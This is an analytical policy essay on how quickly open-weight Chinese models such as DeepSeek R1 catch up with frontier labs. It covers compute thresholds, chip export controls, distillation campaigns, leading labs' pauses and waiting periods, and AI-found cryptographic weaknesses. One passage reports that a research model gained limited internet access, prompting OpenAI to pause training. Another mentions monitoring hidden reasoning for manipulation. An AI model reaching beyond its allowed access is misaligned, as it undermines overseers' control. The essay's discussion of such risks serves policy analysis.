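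Ord acknowledges that counting computation at the time of use would be awkward, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how somebody used it. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that have also been trained to reason at length. R1 would have exceeded that threshold, but at the rate of progress RAND gives, a new model as good as R1 would fall below it in little more than a year.

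### Are thresholds still worth having?

The usual defence is that a threshold only has to catch the first model to reach a dangerous ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make the argument with a simple model. Money buys computation, and computation buys performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements: more developers can reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter new dangers first, and governments that monitor them get some warning before other developers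 reach the same level.

This is a good argument for having thresholds, but the benefit is temporary. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large developers deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The warning is useful if defenders act on it before a model below the threshold can do the same thing, which took a few months in R1's case. Even if the largest developers keep their lead, it may not help much, because many kinds of harm require a fixed level of ability, not the best model. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leading developer can lose its advantage by publishing its weights, since others can then use the model without paying to train it.

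The first model to reach an ability may not exceed the threshold either. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train o1, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which runs on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying under that amount.

Lawmakers can also tie duties to capabilities or revenue. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a capability rule requires someone to test the model, preferably before its release, and a revenue rule misses a small company with a good base model. Computation is still the easiest of the three to measure before training starts,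 so it is a reasonable basis for choosing which models to examine, though it doesn't reliably show whether they are safe.

### The dispute over chip controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered Nvidia's H100, so Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within them, mainly by slowing the links between chips. In October 2023, the US government banned sales of the H800 to China too. When R1 came out, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is worse for training but good for running finished models.

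Many commentators concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's own report gives this argument some support. It describes training with less precise numbers to save memory, and scheduling work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them, which is especially valuable when the links between chips are slow.

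Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for these innovations, since DeepSeek had plenty of chips. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers who wrote about R1 in the newsletter ChinaTalk, add that developing efficient methods takes a lot of trial and error and therefore a lot of chips. DeepSeek had built Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Even if scarcity helped, DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can apply them to many more chips. Evidence that Chinese engineers became more efficient is therefore not enough to show that controls backfire.

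The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also estimated that Chinese companies needed four times as much computation as the leaders to get the same result, with half of that disadvantage coming from training methods and half from data.

Liang's four-fold figure refers to efficiency, so better chips alone would not close the gap, but a chip shortage hurts a less efficient company more.

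The defenders also have the stronger argument about timing. DeepSeek could buy H800s legally for roughly seven months in 2023, and Amodei thinks its H800s probably shipped before the ban. Heim and Huang consider October 2023 the real start of the restrictions, and expected them to have more effect once Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their data centres. They also argue that controls are less effective at stopping a single training run than at limiting a company's other uses of computation. AI companies typically spend 60% to 80% of their computation on serving users, and they need more for experiments and generating training data.

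This defence means accepting that the controls had significant flaws as the US government wrote and enforced them. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes that DeepSeek got its hardware through gaps and delays in the rules. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a much bigger lapse, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) for China's Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND estimates that the dies had the combined computing power of about a million H100s, while estimates of smuggling at the time ran to tens of thousands of chips.

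### What the evidence from 2026 adds

By late 2026 the gap in computing power between the US and China was very large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the visible cooling equipment and its number of chips from Huawei's sales. Their estimate was about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

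Huawei will also find it hard to catch up in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. It is mainly short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more optimistic. He told President Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

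The TSMC lapse may account for many of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold so far. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so these chips used about 2.4 million dies, fewer than TSMC had supplied.

None of this would stop a Chinese company from repeating R1. Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, and could in theory redo V3's entire training in a day and a half. Amodei had predicted that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only for a short time, because most of them would soon be unable to afford it. Nearly two years later, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were releasing strong reasoning models, and the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few months.

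One explanation is that computing power matters less than defenders of the controls believe. Another is that Chinese companies never had to rely on chips located in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Heim and Huang pointed out in January 2025 that the controls did not cover such access.

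The US government closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips will be diverted. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate if it wants the rule relaxed, but the report fits the view that rented American chips have kept Chinese developers close behind. If so, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones during 2027.

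Huawei's chips could soften the effect of export controls, at least for serving users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek says the system already handles large-scale traffic and generates about 138 tokens a second for a single user, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report. This could weaken Heim and Huang's argument, because they expected the controls to have most effect on serving users.

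Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek still cannot buy the computing power it needs, though they expect it to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published their article, had earlier reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But Hugging Face found in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips were beginning to power some training runs.

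American policy could also undo the new rule's effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chip controls can slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they do little to limit the use of a model whose weights are already public. Anyone outside China can run R1 or GLM-5.3 on chips that no export rule restricts. In October 2026 China's government proposed its own export controls on a list of AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology that developers have already released openly, so it would not restrict these models.

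## What does a lead of a few months leave for safety work at the leading laboratories?

A common argument for having safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI is that a careful company with a long lead can use part of that lead for testing, safeguards or a pause and still be ahead.

The argument that a lead gives a company time for safety work assumes that the lead is long enough, that the company is willing to use it for that work, and that rivals do not catch up faster than expected. R1 mainly weakens the first assumption. OpenAI had kept o1's training method and raw reasoning private, yet DeepSeek matched the full o1 model 46 days after OpenAI released it. R1 provides no evidence about whether a company with a long lead would use it for safety work.

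The lead may be longer, or more useful, than it looks. When DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI had already announced o3, so OpenAI's actual lead was longer than the gap between the two releases. American companies also have far more computing power, which should help them stay ahead. Even a short lead lets a company give defenders a new capability before attackers get it.

But a leading laboratory may be limited more by its American competitors than by open-weight developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for three months could therefore lose its whole lead over another American company while staying ahead of every open-weight model.

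Amodei's own case for being ahead depends less on a long lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, new recruits give it as their reason for joining, and competitors copy it. He says this works best for the leading company but also to some extent from behind, and he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is then also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, and that the best practices so far are "woefully inadequate". If a company in second place can also spread good practices, the case for pushing to be first is weaker.

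### Did hiding o1's reasoning protect OpenAI's lead?

OpenAI gave both safety and commercial reasons for hiding o1's raw chain of thought. It wanted the option of monitoring the text for problems such as signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage", but did not say how much each reason counted. It acknowledged disadvantages and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its chain of thought in its answers.

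Hiding o1's reasoning kept rivals from training on it, but they could still reach the same result another way. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, which required no examples of o1's reasoning.

Secrecy also hinders safety work. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal Nature, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of the process.

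### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be better evidence of how easily a rival can learn from a model that anyone can pay to use than of how easily it can catch up alone.

When Nature's referees raised the charge, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. They conceded that its base model had learned from web pages that included AI-generated text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

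That is a fair judgement of the reasoning training. But DeepSeek's denial does not rule out all benefit from OpenAI, and because DeepSeek did not publish its training data, nobody outside the company can check how much the base model gained from OpenAI's text on the web.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek of running an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They also called V3's published training cost of about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

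Their evidence fits later versions of DeepSeek's models better than the R1 of January 2025. Most of the American models they list as sources came out after R1, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but not o1. GPT-4o was far weaker than R1 at competition mathematics, so it seems unlikely that R1 got most of its mathematical ability by copying GPT-4o's answers.

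### How much does distillation shorten the lag?

The case that Chinese developers now learn from American models on a large scale is much stronger. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), one campaign by Alibaba used 151 million exchanges to target the chain-of-thought reasoning of two Claude models. Some of the laboratories fed their own users' conversations into Claude, silently passed customers' requests to it, or bought transcripts from resellers.

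These numbers are large enough to matter. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to turn small open-weight models into good reasoning models, and the Alibaba campaign involved nearly 190 times as many exchanges. But an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months distillation saves the Chinese companies. The American agencies call it the "core" of those companies' strategy without giving a figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified its role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. Prominent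 American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, data and talent, and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. During a two-month American pause, Chinese developers would close two months of the gap if their progress were entirely their own, but only about one month if half of it depended on new American models. Chinese developers could still distil existing models, so the benefit of a pause would take time to appear.

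The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could backfire if a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller. Still, making distillation harder is attractive because it could lengthen a lead without slowing anyone's safety work.

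### What if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards?

A short lag also shortens the time in which a careful company's safeguards are most useful. Once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, they prevent less harm but still cost money and annoy customers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception.

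The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because a developer achieves little by withholding an ability that everyone already has. As a general rule it's risky, because it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards, and the faster open-weight models catch up, the sooner the exception can apply. GLM-5.3 is close to the case OpenAI described, since it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits and testers easily got around its safeguards.

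OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. Each strong open-weight release raises that baseline and makes the next one easier to justify. The NSA, CISA and FBI later listed the smaller gpt-oss model among those that Moonshot had distilled.

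### What did laboratories do with their lead in 2026?

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was the clearest example of a company using its lead for safety. It gave selected defenders about four months with the model before an open-weight model could build exploits roughly as well.

Governments can also impose such restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. Restrictions can also keep out defenders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher said he studied leading models to anticipate new threats, and worried that defenders would have fewer ways to do this as Chinese models improved. Whether restricted access helps therefore depends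 on how many defenders get it.

After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for eleven days when it has to. It is weaker evidence that companies will give up time as a precaution, because OpenAI was responding to a problem that had already occurred.

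Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a better test. The company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 month lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. Better security also protects that lead, since a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once.

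The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and in six weeks Anthropic could still make its next model safer or harder to steal.

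Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a lab is making a sacrifice or using a convenient gap in its schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one model and would use the time for later stages of training. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could help answer such questions.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each version would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. All these estimates assume that companies follow the rule throughout the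 period in which AI speeds up its own development.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

A waiting period does more than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day commitment so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

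None of these measures comes close to the time Amodei himself thinks would be valuable. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. That is longer than any lead he claims for American companies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he too wants companies and governments to coordinate.

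In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

### Can a short lead protect cryptography?

A lead of a few months could help in a case like the cryptography findings of late 2026, but it may not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

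The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Its official US standards rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, but now aim for the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. The move could therefore take almost seven months from the announcement, even for two wealthy companies that know exactly what is wrong.

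The US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, cryptography announcements prompted Raschka to calculate his 93-day lag for open-weight models. That figure compares released models on general benchmarks, but the companies made their discoveries with unreleased models, so it can't be used directly as a deadline. The companies have not said when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the lead is left.

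Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway.

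R1 supports her point about containment. OpenAI kept its method secret, but announcing that it worked helped others look in the right place. Anthropic and OpenAI have now disclosed that the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the new standards, which narrows the search for anyone trying to find them. They could hardly have avoided this, since people need a reason to replace their encryption.

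Even the existence of a finding is hard to keep quiet. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how, in November, Anthropic privately shared a different set of results, on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, with several cryptographers. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before Anthropic published, and the appearance of an expert group set up to give calm advice made the rumours worse. The group found no practical break in the standards already in use.
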